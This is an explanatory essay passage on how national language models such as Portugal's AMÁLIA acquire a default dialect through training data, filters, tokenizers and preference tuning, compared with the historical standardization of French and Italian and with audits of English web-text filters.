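# Whose dialect becomes the default voice of a nationally trained language model

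## What a national language model is and where its default voice comes from

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. This lets it answer questions, draft letters and hold a conversation. A national language model is one that a state or its public institutions build or fund to serve the country's language and public. Portugal released one, AMÁLIA, on 1 July 2026.

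Portugal's recovery plan provided 5.5 million euros for AMÁLIA, with another 1.5 million to follow by 2027, as Amado (2026) reported in *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"*. Sixty researchers spent 18 months on the project. The Government of Portugal's *LLM AMALIA shows Portugal's potential* (2026) mistakenly gives the 5.5 million figure as 5.5 billion. In September a cabinet resolution opened a second phase with 1.8 million euros and plans for image, voice and administrative tools, according to Tek Notícias' *AMÁLIA avança para a próxima fase de desenvolvimento com agentes de IA* (2026). The minister for state reform has since told parliament that the culture, education, justice and defence sectors already use the model, and that it does not compete with the large commercial ones, as Andrade (2026) reported in *Gonçalo Matias*.

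AMÁLIA has nine billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which makes it small by 2026 standards. Anyone can download it. According to the model card, amalia-llm's *AMALIA 9B 0626 SFT*, the universities and research centres that developed it also published the data for the last two stages of training. A sister model, *AMALIA-VL*, handles images as well as text.

Portugal has about eleven million people and Brazil more than two hundred million, so most Portuguese text online is Brazilian, and a model trained on the web learns mostly Brazilian Portuguese. Project slides from the national web archive, Arquivo.pt's *Assistente Multimodal Automático de Linguagem com IA* (2025), list the big commercial models' trouble keeping European and Brazilian Portuguese apart as one of the reasons to build AMÁLIA.

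### Variety, standard, dialect, register

"I am waiting for the bus" is *Estou à espera do autocarro* in Lisbon and *Estou esperando o ônibus* in São Paulo. The sentences use different words for "bus" and different ways of expressing an ongoing action. They belong to different *varieties*, the neutral term for forms of a language that groups of speakers share.

Both of these varieties are also *standard languages*, which dictionaries and grammars codify and schools, offices and publishers enforce. A *dialect* is a variety that belongs to a region or social group and lacks this institutional backing. Dialects have grammar too, and sometimes a standard elsewhere has adopted the same grammar. In the Alentejo, in southern Portugal, many people say *estou esperando* ("I am waiting"), using the gerund as Brazilians do, while the Portuguese standard is *estou à espera* or *estou a esperar*.

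*Register* is a way of speaking or writing that suits a situation. A Lisbon lawyer writes to a court in one register and to her sister in another, though both may be standard Portuguese. The *prestige register* is the one people associate with education and authority, usually the formal written standard.

A model's *default voice* is the variety and register it writes in when the user has not asked for a particular one. Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *P3B3*, directly measured which variety of Portuguese models default to. They had two linguists write 74 short conversations about everyday topics such as transport and shopping, with no hint of Brazil or Portugal in the wording. They gave these to about twenty models and scored the replies from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European). They then repeated the test with an explicit request for one variety or the other.

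| Model | No request | Asked for Brazilian | Asked for European |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMÁLIA-9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B (European research model) | 22.5 | 9.6 | 88.5 |
| Gervásio-8B (Llama, adapted for Portugal) | 12.7 | 11.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Sabiá-4 (built for Brazil) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |

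The first column shows the default voice and the last shows something closer to an ability, and the two differ widely. Sabiá-4 can write European Portuguese well but almost never does without being asked. AMÁLIA defaults to European Portuguese and still uses a good deal of it when the user asks for Brazilian.

These numbers warrant some caution because the AMÁLIA project funded the benchmark, the researchers overlap with the model's team, and the judge that assigned the scores, Gemini-3-Flash, is also one of the models being scored. The direction of the result is still reliable. On 200 replies, the judge agreed with two human experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other, and two simpler classifiers also put AMÁLIA well ahead of the rest when nobody had asked for a particular variety of Portuguese.

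A model that writes in European Portuguese can still be inaccurate, even about Portugal. When the magazine Sábado tried AMALIA for *Os delírios de AMALIA, a IA portuguesa* (2026), the model invented names and facts and got Portuguese history wrong.

### Why states build them

The best argument for a national model is in the first column of that table. Without AMÁLIA, a Portuguese pupil who asks most open models for help with an essay gets Brazilian vocabulary and grammar without having chosen them. Portugal's ten million people cannot write as much as Brazil's two hundred million, but a state can train a model on its own archive to defend a standard with fewer speakers against a larger one abroad.

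A cheaper way to get a European Portuguese voice is to ask a foreign model for it. Gemini-3-Flash scored higher than AMÁLIA once the prompt named European Portuguese. One line of instruction would be enough if the only aim were a chatbot that writes *autocarro* for "bus", but most people never write that line. A ministry with court or defence files also has reasons unrelated to dialect for running its own model.

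Much of the official case for national language models rests on reasons other than language. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026) describes a growing family of national models meant to let public institutions hold, inspect and operate the system themselves, without depending on a handful of private companies. None of them claims to beat the large commercial models in general. The builders tend to be universities and public bodies, such as the consortium in Portugal, the National Library in Norway (Borealis) and the two federal institutes of technology in Switzerland (Apertus). In an interview for Lusa's *Portugal* (2026), Paulo Dimas, who heads Portugal's Centre for Responsible AI, listed linguistic sovereignty as one aim, alongside sovereignty over data and over "our culture, our principles".

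The argument for protecting "our" Portuguese from Brazilian influence treats Portugal as having one voice, and so does P3B3, whose scale has a single endpoint for the whole country. Linguists who read the replies for Ferreira and colleagues counted gerund constructions among the signs that a model was drifting toward Brazilian Portuguese. But people in the Alentejo use these constructions too, so someone from there who writes the way she talks would also seem to be drifting toward Brazilian. A model built to preserve the Portuguese standard also brings that standard to people in Portugal who speak other varieties, much as French schools once brought one variety of French to the provinces. This leaves open which of Portugal's own varieties the national model speaks.

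### How training produces the voice

A model can have a default voice without anyone choosing it. The voice builds up over several stages, which AMÁLIA's developers documented unusually well. Unless another source is named, the details below come from *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026).

The team collected text by copying 195 terabytes of archived web pages and free books from Arquivo.pt. A web archive holds only what was published online, so its text comes largely from newspapers, ministries and companies, and little of it comes from people who mostly talk rather than write.

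The first filtering rule removed every address ending in ".br". It checked only the address, so a Brazilian blog on a ".com" address could get past it. A program then estimated how likely each page was to be in Portuguese at all and dropped those below a threshold, as Gomes (2026) explains in *Amália IA*. Other rules removed repetitive text, such as a television promotion that appeared twice with only the date changed. Removing duplicates cut one collection from 6.7 million entries to about 545,000. Finally, a quality filter sorted the remaining pages into high, medium and low quality, and the team kept the top two groups, which totalled 5.8 billion tokens.

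The language threshold and the quality filter could plausibly remove dialect text. Such programs learn what good Portuguese looks like from examples, most of them written in the standard, so a page that spells Azorean speech the way it sounds will look less like Portuguese than a newspaper article does. Neither Gomes nor Simplício and colleagues report how many such pages, if any, were filtered out of AMÁLIA's training data.

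Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The tokenizer's vocabulary is based on how often these appear in some body of text, so frequent spellings tend to stay whole and rare ones tend to break into pieces. Rare spellings therefore take longer to process and, where a company charges by the token, cost more. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms and found that tokenizers generally encoded the American one more compactly, even though both standards are rich and well documented. The gap should be larger for a dialect without a settled spelling.

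During pretraining, the model reads the tokens in order and adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to whatever comes next. If *ônibus* follows "I am waiting for the" nine times as often as *autocarro* does, a well-fitted model will give it about nine times the probability. The default voice starts here, with each dialect's share of the text. Nayeem and Rafiei measured this imbalance in English. American spellings made up 73 percent of the matched pairs in Wikipedia and 87 percent in a large collection of books, and they were more common in all six of the text collections examined.

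The team built AMÁLIA from EuroLLM-9B, an existing European model, by redoing the last stretch of its pretraining with the archive text mixed in. That text made up only about one token in twenty of the new mixture. Something in this recipe worked where fine-tuning alone did not. Gervásio-8B, a Llama model that other researchers fine-tuned for European Portuguese, scores almost the same as plain Llama in the first column of the table. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining matters a great deal. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because AMÁLIA also differed from Gervásio-8B in its example answers and starting model.

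A freshly pretrained model continues text. To make it answer questions, developers train it on questions paired with good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. For AMÁLIA, Portugal's national model, the European Portuguese part of this material is largely synthetic. It was generated mainly by Gemma 3-27B, a Google model that the team judged the best open model for European Portuguese. A Portuguese linguist also curated 200 examples by hand, covering areas such as idiom, spelling and wordplay, but these make up only about 19,000 tokens in a mixture of more than three billion. AMÁLIA therefore learned its conversational manner largely from European Portuguese generated by an American company's model.

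*Preference tuning.* In this stage the model learns to produce answers that people, or programs standing in for them, rate more highly. Raters see two answers, A and B, to the same question and pick one. The usual formula for turning such choices into a training signal is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r is a score, a single number for how much raters like an answer. The probability that a rater prefers answer A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A is ahead by 1, and 88 percent if A is ahead by 2. A reward model is a program that learns to assign these scores by adjusting them until the formula reproduces the raters' choices.

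Each answer gets one score, r, however much the raters disagree. Suppose an answer in the standard and an answer in a dialect say the same thing, and four out of five raters prefer the standard. The formula fits this with a score difference of about 1.39. Tuning pushes the model toward high scores, not toward matching the raters' split, so the tuned model won't use the dialect a fifth of the time. In the usual theory, full optimization multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. AMÁLIA's team set β to 0.1. With that value, a four-to-one preference multiplies the odds by four to the tenth power, roughly a million. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it can still make the model choose the majority's preference almost every time.

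The AMÁLIA team first used a program, the existing reward model ArmoRM, to rate the model's answers. The team drew 200,000 prompts, had the model write 32 answers to each, and kept the answers ArmoRM scored highest and lowest as a pair. The model improved overall, but it got worse at mathematics, at following instructions and at some of its Portuguese. The team then added more Portuguese pairs and other material, for 478,000 pairs in all. On a test of 70 sentences where the model must choose between a European and a Brazilian word, the final model's score fell from 71.4 to 67.1 percent, a difference of three sentences. But when explicitly asked to write European Portuguese, it did so more consistently than before.

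The last stage is the system prompt, a text that the service's operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can specify which variety of the language to use, and a capable model will comply. Ferreira and colleagues instead put their request for European Portuguese in the user's first message, and found that models with a weak command of that variety drifted back toward Brazilian Portuguese as the conversation went on. An instruction can only elicit a variety that the model learned in the earlier stages.

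### Understanding a dialect, writing it, sharing its speakers' values

People who say that a model "speaks" their variety may mean that it understands them, writes the way they do, or reflects their values. A model can do one of these without the others, even when the varieties are as similar as European and Brazilian Portuguese.

Simplício and colleagues compared AMÁLIA with Qwen 3-8B, a Chinese model of about the same size, on the open questions from Portugal's national school exams in Portuguese. A third model marked the answers by the official criteria, giving Qwen 77.3 and AMÁLIA 66.0. But Qwen was much worse at keeping to European Portuguese. When the researchers told it to write that variety, it scored 18.9 out of 100, against AMÁLIA's 95.9. A dialect speaker may well find that a model similarly understands everything she says but answers in a different dialect.

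Values are even further removed from voice. Pita tested whether AMÁLIA can recognise moral judgements about authority in 748 Reddit texts that another model had adapted into European Portuguese. AMÁLIA scored 0.71 against human annotators' labels, not far below the 0.77 of a model eight times its size. When Pita broke the definition of the concept into small yes-or-no questions and combined the answers by a fixed rule, AMÁLIA's score dropped to 0.36, while the score of the largest model in the comparison barely changed. Much of AMÁLIA's earlier agreement with the annotators seems to have come from surface cues, such as general outrage near the mention of a president. The study covers only one concept and one set of texts, and it tests how a model reads moral views, not which views its own answers favour. It does show that little else can be inferred from a model's fluency.

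The views a model's answers favour depend heavily on who did the rating. AMÁLIA's preference data included one safety set tailored to the Portuguese cultural context. Most of the rest came from ArmoRM's scores, public collections, and pairs that set a stronger model's answer against a weaker one's. The "principles" in Dimas's list of sovereignties played a small part in this data, and Simplício and colleagues record no role for the principles of any particular group within Portugal.

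## How France and Italy made one variety the national language

European states had to choose which variety would become the national language. In *Dialect, Language, Nation* (1966), the linguist Einar Haugen split this process into four steps.

*Selection* means choosing the variety on which the standard will be based. *Codification* fixes its form in spelling rules, grammars and dictionaries, ideally until every word has one spelling and every meaning has one word. *Elaboration* extends its uses to law, science and administration. *Acceptance* means people adopt it, and Haugen thought a small but influential group was enough to sustain a standard.

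Selecting a variety causes the most trouble, because the people who already speak it get "a headstart in the race for power and position". If a recognised elite has its own way of speaking, that variety will almost always be selected. A country can also end up with two standards, as Norway did.

Haugen mostly pictured an elite deliberately choosing the standard variety. Joseph, Rutten and Vosters (2020), in *Dialect, language, nation*, call this engineered standardization. They contrast it with circumstantial standardization, in which a variety becomes usual for law or literature and then becomes the standard without anyone planning it. Both kinds occurred in France and Italy.

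### France: the capital's language and the village school

An ordinance of 1539 made French the official language of the king's administration. Provincial elites learned it, while most people went on speaking Occitan, Breton, Basque, Alsatian and many other languages (Yan Lespoux, *Foreigners from within?*, 2021).

Nobody had compared the competing varieties on merit. Critics made this point to the priest and revolutionary deputy Henri Grégoire, arguing that if Paris had stood south of the Loire, the nation would probably be speaking the language of the troubadours. Grégoire reported the objection in his *Rapport du représentant Grégoire sur la nécessité d’établir l’uniformité de la langue* (1794) but never really answered it. He replied that no southern writer could match Pascal, Fénelon or Rousseau. But a capital attracts writers as well as officials, so the stronger literature was partly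 a result of where the capital happened to be.

The French Revolution began with a multilingual language policy. In January 1790 a decree authorised translating the laws into all the languages of France, and a man named Dugas ran an agency that translated them for about thirty southern departments. In the same year the Abbé Grégoire sent out a survey on the *patois*, a dismissive word for rural speech. The University of Montpellier's commentary *Rapport de l'Abbé Grégoire* singles out question 29, which asked about the religious and political importance of completely destroying the local patois.

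By 1794 the government had come to see translation as slow and expensive. On 4 June Grégoire told the National Convention that at least six million French people did not know the national language. He said that about as many more could not keep up a conversation in it, and that no more than three million spoke it "purely". French was the only language spoken in about fifteen departments, by his count.

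The three million people who Grégoire said spoke French "purely" were a little over a tenth of the 27 million then living in France, but the figure is often repeated without the word "purely". Blanc and Kubo (2021) write in *Schools, Language, and Nations* that only ten percent of the population spoke French at the time of the Revolution. But if we subtract Grégoire's two groups of six million who could not hold a conversation in French, up to fifteen million people remain who could, most of them in a French he thought impure. Both totals are uncertain, because he had no language census and was arguing for a policy. The share of French speakers could be a tenth or about half, depending on whether people who spoke this impure French are counted.

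The codification of French was further along, since the Académie française had published its dictionary in 1694. After Grégoire's speech, the Convention nationale nevertheless used its *Décret sur la nécessité d’établir l’uniformité de la langue française* to order a report on how to produce a new grammar and vocabulary.

Grégoire was more worried about what Haugen would call elaboration. The Académie had neglected the vocabulary of the trades and sciences. He complained that one vine stock had thirty names in parts of the south, and that country people often could not understand even the most practical books. He wanted cheap pamphlets on weather and physics, and patriotic songs. He even suggested requiring couples to prove they could read, write and speak French before they married.

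In July the Convention made French the only legal language for public and private documents, with violations punishable by six months in prison and dismissal. Robespierre fell from power a week later, and the deputies suspended the law in September.

French gained acceptance slowly, through the schools. The Guizot law of 1833 required a boys' school in every municipality with more than 500 inhabitants, a teachers' college in every department and a corps of inspectors. The Ferry laws of 1881 and 1882 made schooling free, secular and compulsory from six to thirteen. Lespoux points out that none of these laws banned regional languages. But children all over the country read in an 1875 schoolbook that "our mother tongue is French", and some educators wanted teachers to speak only French to six-year-olds, as a mother would to a baby.

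Many teachers also used the "symbol", an object they gave to the first child they caught speaking patois. That child passed it on to the next one caught, and the teacher punished whoever held it at the end of the day. The practice was not universal, but there are many accounts of it, and in some places it lasted at least until the Second World War. Parents concluded that speaking French would help their children get a job.

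To isolate the effect of the schools, Blanc and Kubo digitised a survey of the languages people spoke in each municipality and used a regression discontinuity design. They compared municipalities just above and just below 500 inhabitants, the cutoff created by the Guizot law, because these should otherwise be much alike. They found that state-sponsored schooling made the country's language more uniform. In *The Making of France*, Blanc (2026) adds that this depended on educated local elites and on people wanting education.

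The timing varied. In *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), Eugen Weber argues that rural France became French between 1870 and 1914, through roads, railways and conscription as well as schools. In *Peasants Into Frenchmen?* (1995), however, Baycroft found that French spread in French Flanders mainly before 1860 and after 1945. Flemish peasants became loyal to France between those periods, decades before they adopted its language and culture. This counts against Grégoire's view that a single republic needed a single language.

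Once French was dominant, the state slightly eased its restrictions on regional languages. A ministerial circular of 1925 still prohibited them in schools. The Deixonne law of 1951 then let volunteer teachers give volunteer pupils one hour a week of Breton, Basque, Catalan or Occitan, outside normal school hours. The deputy Paul Molac, in a committee record of the Assemblée nationale (2021), said that the law tied this teaching to its usefulness for learning French. Officials feared that concessions to Breton would prompt demands from Alsace, and Alsatian was not admitted until 1988.

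Since 2008, France's constitution has listed regional languages as part of the national heritage, but this gives their speakers no particular rights. The constitutional judges had earlier rejected parts of a European charter because those parts implied a right to use a language other than French in public life (ruling reprinted in the file for the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2011*, 2011).

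The pattern of language learning in Grégoire's France reversed over about a century and a half. Children used to start school speaking a regional language and learn French there. Nearly all of them now speak French before they start, and those who learn a regional language do so in class (Euzet and Kerlogot, 2021).

### Italy: a standard taken from books

Italy had a standard language more than three centuries before it had a state. In 1525 the Venetian scholar Pietro Bembo argued that Italians should model their verse on Petrarch and their prose on Boccaccio, two fourteenth-century Florentines. No national government backed him, but writers and printers who wanted readers beyond their own city had good reason to agree. In 1612 the Accademia della Crusca in Florence codified this language in a dictionary drawn largely from the old authors. Most people who wrote it, including Bembo, had learned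 it from books.

The kingdom that unified Italy in 1861 had its capital at Turin, in Piedmont. If political power had determined the national language, as it did in France, Piedmontese would have become the standard. Italy adopted Tuscan instead because admired books were written in it. Piedmontese therefore counts as a dialect, although Haugen regarded it as a language by every linguistic test, with a long written tradition.

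Few people spoke Italian when Italy was unified. In 1963 the linguist Tullio De Mauro estimated that about 600,000 out of 25 million did, or 2.5 percent. He assumed that outside Tuscany and Rome only people with schooling beyond the primary level could have learned the language. In 1982 Arrigo Castellani arrived at nearly ten percent, chiefly by counting all Tuscans, literate or not, because their everyday speech was so close to the standard. As with Grégoire's three million, the disagreement is mostly about who counts as a speaker.

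The new Italian state asked the novelist Alessandro Manzoni how to spread a common language. Manzoni, who was from Milan, had rewritten his novel *I promessi sposi* to bring it closer to the way educated Florentines talked. In his 1868 report he proposed that the country adopt this spoken Florentine rather than the Florentine of Boccaccio, with a new dictionary to record it and Tuscan teachers to bring it to schools in other regions.

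The linguist Graziadio Isaia Ascoli objected in 1873, starting with the dictionary's title, *Novo vocabolario*. Florentines said *novo* for "new", but the rest of literate Italy had long written *nuovo*, and he saw no reason for everyone to change a word they already shared. He thought Manzoni was imitating France even though Italy had no city like Paris, where the whole country's intellectual life came together. Germany had no such city either, but it had built a common language through its schools, books and scholarship. He thought Italy lacked one because too few people took part in written culture, and that a common language would follow if more did.

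Events mostly proved him right. About three quarters of Italians could not read in 1861, and an 1877 law made schooling compulsory only from ages six to nine. Conscription brought together young men from different regions. After the Second World War millions moved to the industrial cities, and from 1954 television brought spoken Italian into homes where nobody had used it. The language that spread this way was not Manzoni's Florentine, and Italians today write *nuovo*. The dialects also remained in use longer than in France. In a 2015 survey by the national statistics institute, 14 percent of people still spoke mainly dialect at home and another 32 percent mixed it with Italian.

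### Why people accept a standard that is not theirs

The "symbol" gave the child holding it a reason to switch to French, but coercion doesn't explain why adults who speak another variety so often agree that the standard is better. Linguists call that belief standard language ideology. James and Lesley Milroy traced it to an intolerance of optional variation, the idea that if two forms exist, one of them must be wrong. Joseph and colleagues count this among the Milroys' main additions to Haugen's scheme. Rosina Lippi-Green, writing about American English in 1997, emphasised who benefits. She described a bias towards an idealised, uniform way of speaking that powerful institutions uphold. This way of speaking is supposedly modelled on writing but draws mostly on the speech of the upper middle class.

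A standard language works best when nobody hears it as anyone's in particular. Unlike a dialect, it appears not to reveal its speaker's background. In *Standardizing Minority Languages*, Lane, Costa and De Korne (2018) borrow the phrase "a voice from nowhere" for this ideal and trace it to seventeenth- and eighteenth-century philosophers who wanted a language free of any hint of place or class.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who came from a Gascon-speaking part of the south-west, explained acceptance of the standard language as the result of a market in which some ways of speaking bring better exam marks and jobs, for instance, than others. Once a state has one school system and one labour market, every variety is judged against the standard. Even people who speak the standard badly recognise its value, because it affects them whenever they apply for something. So they correct their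 own speech and raise their children in the standard without being forced to.

His best-known example dates from 1974, when the mayor of Pau addressed an audience in Béarnais, the local variety of Gascon, and a newspaper reported that people were greatly moved. A farmer doing the same would hardly have had that effect. The mayor could gain from using the dialect because everybody knew he spoke standard French well. In 1794, Grégoire had similarly recalled aristocrats who used patois to show a patronising friendliness to "little people".

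Grégoire made a good egalitarian case for a standard language. He argued that citizens should take turns holding office. Those who couldn't write the language of the law would draft bad documents and harm other people's rights, but if they were kept out of office, a small class that knew the language would run everything. *Linguistic Politics during the French Revolution* describes Parisian French as indispensable to anyone who wanted to rise in society. Leaving Breton farmers with only Breton would not have changed that, and they would still have needed interpreters in court.

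A common language also lets a teacher trained in Lille work in Toulouse. Minorities often want a standard of their own for similar reasons, since it helps them get schoolbooks and official recognition. Lane and colleagues warn that a minority standard can hurt speakers who then fall short of both it and the national one. Lespoux thinks teaching everyone French was harmful only because it was taught in place of the regional languages rather than beside them. Grégoire's argument about public office did not require people to stop speaking Occitan.

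### How far the analogy with language models goes

Choosing training text for a language model resembles selecting a dialect as the national standard. Italy is a closer precedent than France because Bembo also derived a standard from a body of text. But he gave more weight to the writers he admired, so a few dead Florentines could count for more than every living Italian writer. Pretraining weights text by quantity, so Brazilian Portuguese counts for more than European Portuguese because there is more of it on the web.

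AMÁLIA's developers made a deliberate choice between varieties of Portuguese when they removed Brazilian addresses. The selection among Portugal's own varieties was unplanned, since no one set out to prefer Lisbon to the Azores. Some other countries still choose a standard explicitly. South Korea officially defines its standard as the speech of educated people in Seoul, and China promotes Putonghua, or standard Mandarin, by law.

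Filters and tokenizers help codify a language, though neither contains rules of grammar. Joseph and colleagues discuss "implicit codification", in which a community settles on norms without stating them. A quality filter trained on examples to recognize good text comes close to this.

The printing press may be the better parallel for a tokenizer. Joseph and colleagues cite an argument that German spelling converged in the sixteenth century more because of technical changes in printing than because scholars kept laying down norms. A tokenizer likewise splits some spellings into fewer pieces than others without marking any as wrong. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) shows a tokenizer splitting the English word "tokenization" neatly into two parts and its Irish equivalent, *ionchomharthú*, into five that don't match how the word is built. Single dialect words can break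 into five or six pieces. The extra pieces cost more and fill up the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, so a conversation in dialect has to be shorter.

Ascoli could find the word he objected to by reading the dictionary's title page, and the editors could have changed it. A dialect speaker can't dispute a filter in the same way, because she has no way of knowing that it dropped her village's website. A tokenizer's vocabulary is also hard to change once a model has been trained on it.

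A dialect may have the most to lose in elaboration. Haugen cites the linguist Heinz Kloss's observation that new written languages tend to start with humour and folklore, move on to poetry and stories, and reach the crucial stage only with serious expository prose. If the dialect text on the web consists mainly of jokes and song lyrics, a model may learn to joke in the dialect but not to explain a tax form in it. Meanwhile, it uses the standard for everything, including the casual chat that French schools and Italian dictionaries largely left to dialect.

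The comparison of preference tuning with acceptance is the weakest of the four, because acceptance is a change in people's habits and tuning changes the model's. A rater who marks one answer above another is correcting the model as a teacher corrects a pupil. Haugen later renamed his fourth step, first "propagation" and then "implementation", to cover active efforts to spread a standard. Those words fit tuning better, although tuning spreads the standard to a machine. Whether the public accepts the result is a separate question, and acceptance would show in people beginning to write more like the model they use. Bourdieu's account gives a reason to expect this, at least in job applications and school essays. But users aren't made to hold a "symbol", and they can ignore a chatbot's style far more easily than a pupil could ignore a teacher.

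As the Portuguese test showed, they can also ask the model for another variety it has learned, a choice that village schools under the Ferry laws did not offer.

### Do state-funded models aim at a uniform nation?

The linguist Britta Schneider sees language models as a product of standardization. As Platzgummer and colleagues summarise her argument, national languages, universal schooling and mass literacy produced an enormous quantity of text that is uniform enough to model statistically. To predict the next word, a program needs many earlier examples of that word spelled the same way. On this view, Grégoire and the Crusca helped create the conditions for training language models.

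That account of how the text came to exist is right, but it doesn't make uniformity strictly necessary. Platzgummer and colleagues point out that models work to some degree in varieties without a standard. One of their cases is the German dialects of South Tyrol, in northern Italy. About 300,000 people use these dialects every day and often write to each other in them, but models' training text contains very little of them. A model that has learned German from standard text can probably apply much of it to a dialect, even with nonstandard spellings. How well the model handles a dialect then depends on how closely the dialect resembles a standard, which puts speakers of more distant varieties at a disadvantage.

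Schneider also argues that the makers of commercial models, unlike the nation-builders, do not aim to create a linguistically uniform national population. They want customers, and the public they create is global. A company has no reason to mind if a paying user writes Occitan. Platzgummer and colleagues leave open how the models will affect variation within a language, because firms may find it profitable to tailor a model's speech to each user.

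National models complicate this contrast because states fund them for a national purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, reports that the head of Serbia's e-government services announced a national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty", and that Lithuania is investing almost ten million euros a year in language resources such as text collections. In 2022, Spain allocated a billion euros over five years.

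Haugen described the national ideal as "internal cohesion—external distinction". Grégoire mainly wanted cohesion, while the governments that fund models today talk mostly about distinction. Portugal wants a model that does not sound Brazilian, and several states want to depend less on American companies. None of the official aims for AMÁLIA resembles Grégoire's wish to wipe out the patois. In that respect, Schneider's contrast holds even for publicly funded models.

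It is weaker on effects. The Guizot and Ferry laws did not explicitly target the regional languages either, but they put one variety in every classroom and tied career prospects to it. If a ministry makes a model like AMÁLIA the usual way to get help with an essay or a form, then whatever its intentions, the ministry will be distributing one variety to everyone.

A state can fund more than one variety. Kayser-Bril notes that Spain's plan also covers Basque, Galician, Catalan and Valencian. He suspects that one motive is to outdo independence-minded regional governments, and the plan openly aims to dominate AI services in Latin America. Galician speakers may still get a better model. But all four varieties already have official standing and a written standard. For a dialect of Spanish with neither, the model would still have only what it picked up from the web.

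## English web text: which writers the filters keep

Most builders of language models start from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and throw nearly all of it away. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran several standard filters over a random sample of the archive. Requiring pages to be in English left 28 percent of the text. A fuller set of rules against repetition and junk left 13 percent, and a well-known recipe that also removes duplicates and applies a quality filter left 2 percent.

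Many of the discarded pages are boilerplate, code, pornography or spam. But if the filters also discard a dialect's pages, the model learns little from them, however many people write in that dialect. Most research on whose writing the filters remove concerns English, and much of that concerns African American English (AAE), the variety that many Black Americans speak.

### How a quality filter works

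The usual example is the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to distinguish 240 million words of reference text from 240 million words of random Common Crawl pages by their words and short word sequences. The reference text came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The classifier sorted 92 percent of new examples correctly.

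The classifier learns a weight for each word. The weight is above zero if the word is more typical of the reference text and below zero if it is more typical of random pages. To score a new page, the program adds up the weights and puts the total through the same kind of formula that preference tuning uses:

P(page resembles the reference text) = 1 / (1 + exp(−total))

Suppose two people post the same news about a bus. One writes, "The bus doesn't run on Sundays, and nobody is fixing the shelter." The other writes, "The bus don't run on Sundays, and ain't nobody fixing the shelter." Suppose the filter gives the words they share a total score of 0.4. In the first post, *doesn't* adds 0.1 and *is* adds 0.3, for a total of 0.8 and a probability of 69 percent. In the second, *don't* subtracts 0.2 and *ain't* subtracts 1, for a total of −0.8 and a probability of 31 percent. If the builder drops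 everything below 50 percent, only the first post enters the training text.

These weights are invented, but a filter can produce similar ones without anyone writing a rule against *ain't*. If the word were about 2.7 times as common in random pages as in the reference text, its weight would be roughly −1. Topic words get weights the same way, so a long dialect page about an election might still pass.

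### What the first audits found

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published the first large audit to break down the losses by dialect, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages that Google researchers had used to train a model called T5. C4's builders had applied a cruder kind of filter, a *blocklist*, which removed any page containing even one word from a list of mostly sexual or abusive terms. The list originally kept those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

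Dodge and colleagues sorted pages by dialect using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. By this measure, the blocklist removed 42 percent of pages in African American English (AAE) and 32 percent of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2 percent of those in English associated with white Americans. The classifier labeled 97.8 percent of pages in the finished corpus as white-associated English and 0.07 percent as AAE.

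Much of what the blocklist removed was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31 percent belonged to groups with largely sexual content, and other groups dealt with medicine, science or law. The list also included a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and that causes less offence when they use it, but the filter matches single words and so removes the page regardless of who is speaking.

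A year later, Gururangan and colleagues tested a learned filter, their copy of GPT-3's, on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools that they could match to data on the surrounding area. Schools in richer, better-educated and more urban places got higher scores, but each effect was modest. Scores were about one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. All the factors together explained 14 percent of the variation between schools.

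The study did not measure dialect, and most school journalism is probably in standard English. Some of the link to wealth may come from what the pupils chose to write about. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using *I*, *we* or *you* lowered scores by about 5 points, which could affect dialect writing more than standard English, since people write in dialect mostly when addressing each other.

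A high score did not indicate quality by other measures. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as well as those from reliable ones, and Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poems tended to score below fan fiction.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used pages where website owners describe themselves to find out whose writing the filters remove. They gathered 10.3 million sites with these pages, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. With a GPT-3-style filter, dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed a third of the pages by home inspectors. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth preserved 38 percent of the pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five learned quality filters.

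Lucy and colleagues found that one widely used set of filtering rules removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals', partly because business pages tend to be short and repetitive. They had expected organisations to do better because organisations can afford editors. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores. These results are mildly good news for people who write in dialect on their own websites. But the dataset contained only pages that a language identifier had rated as probably English, so it excluded any dialect pages that failed that test.

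### Language identification

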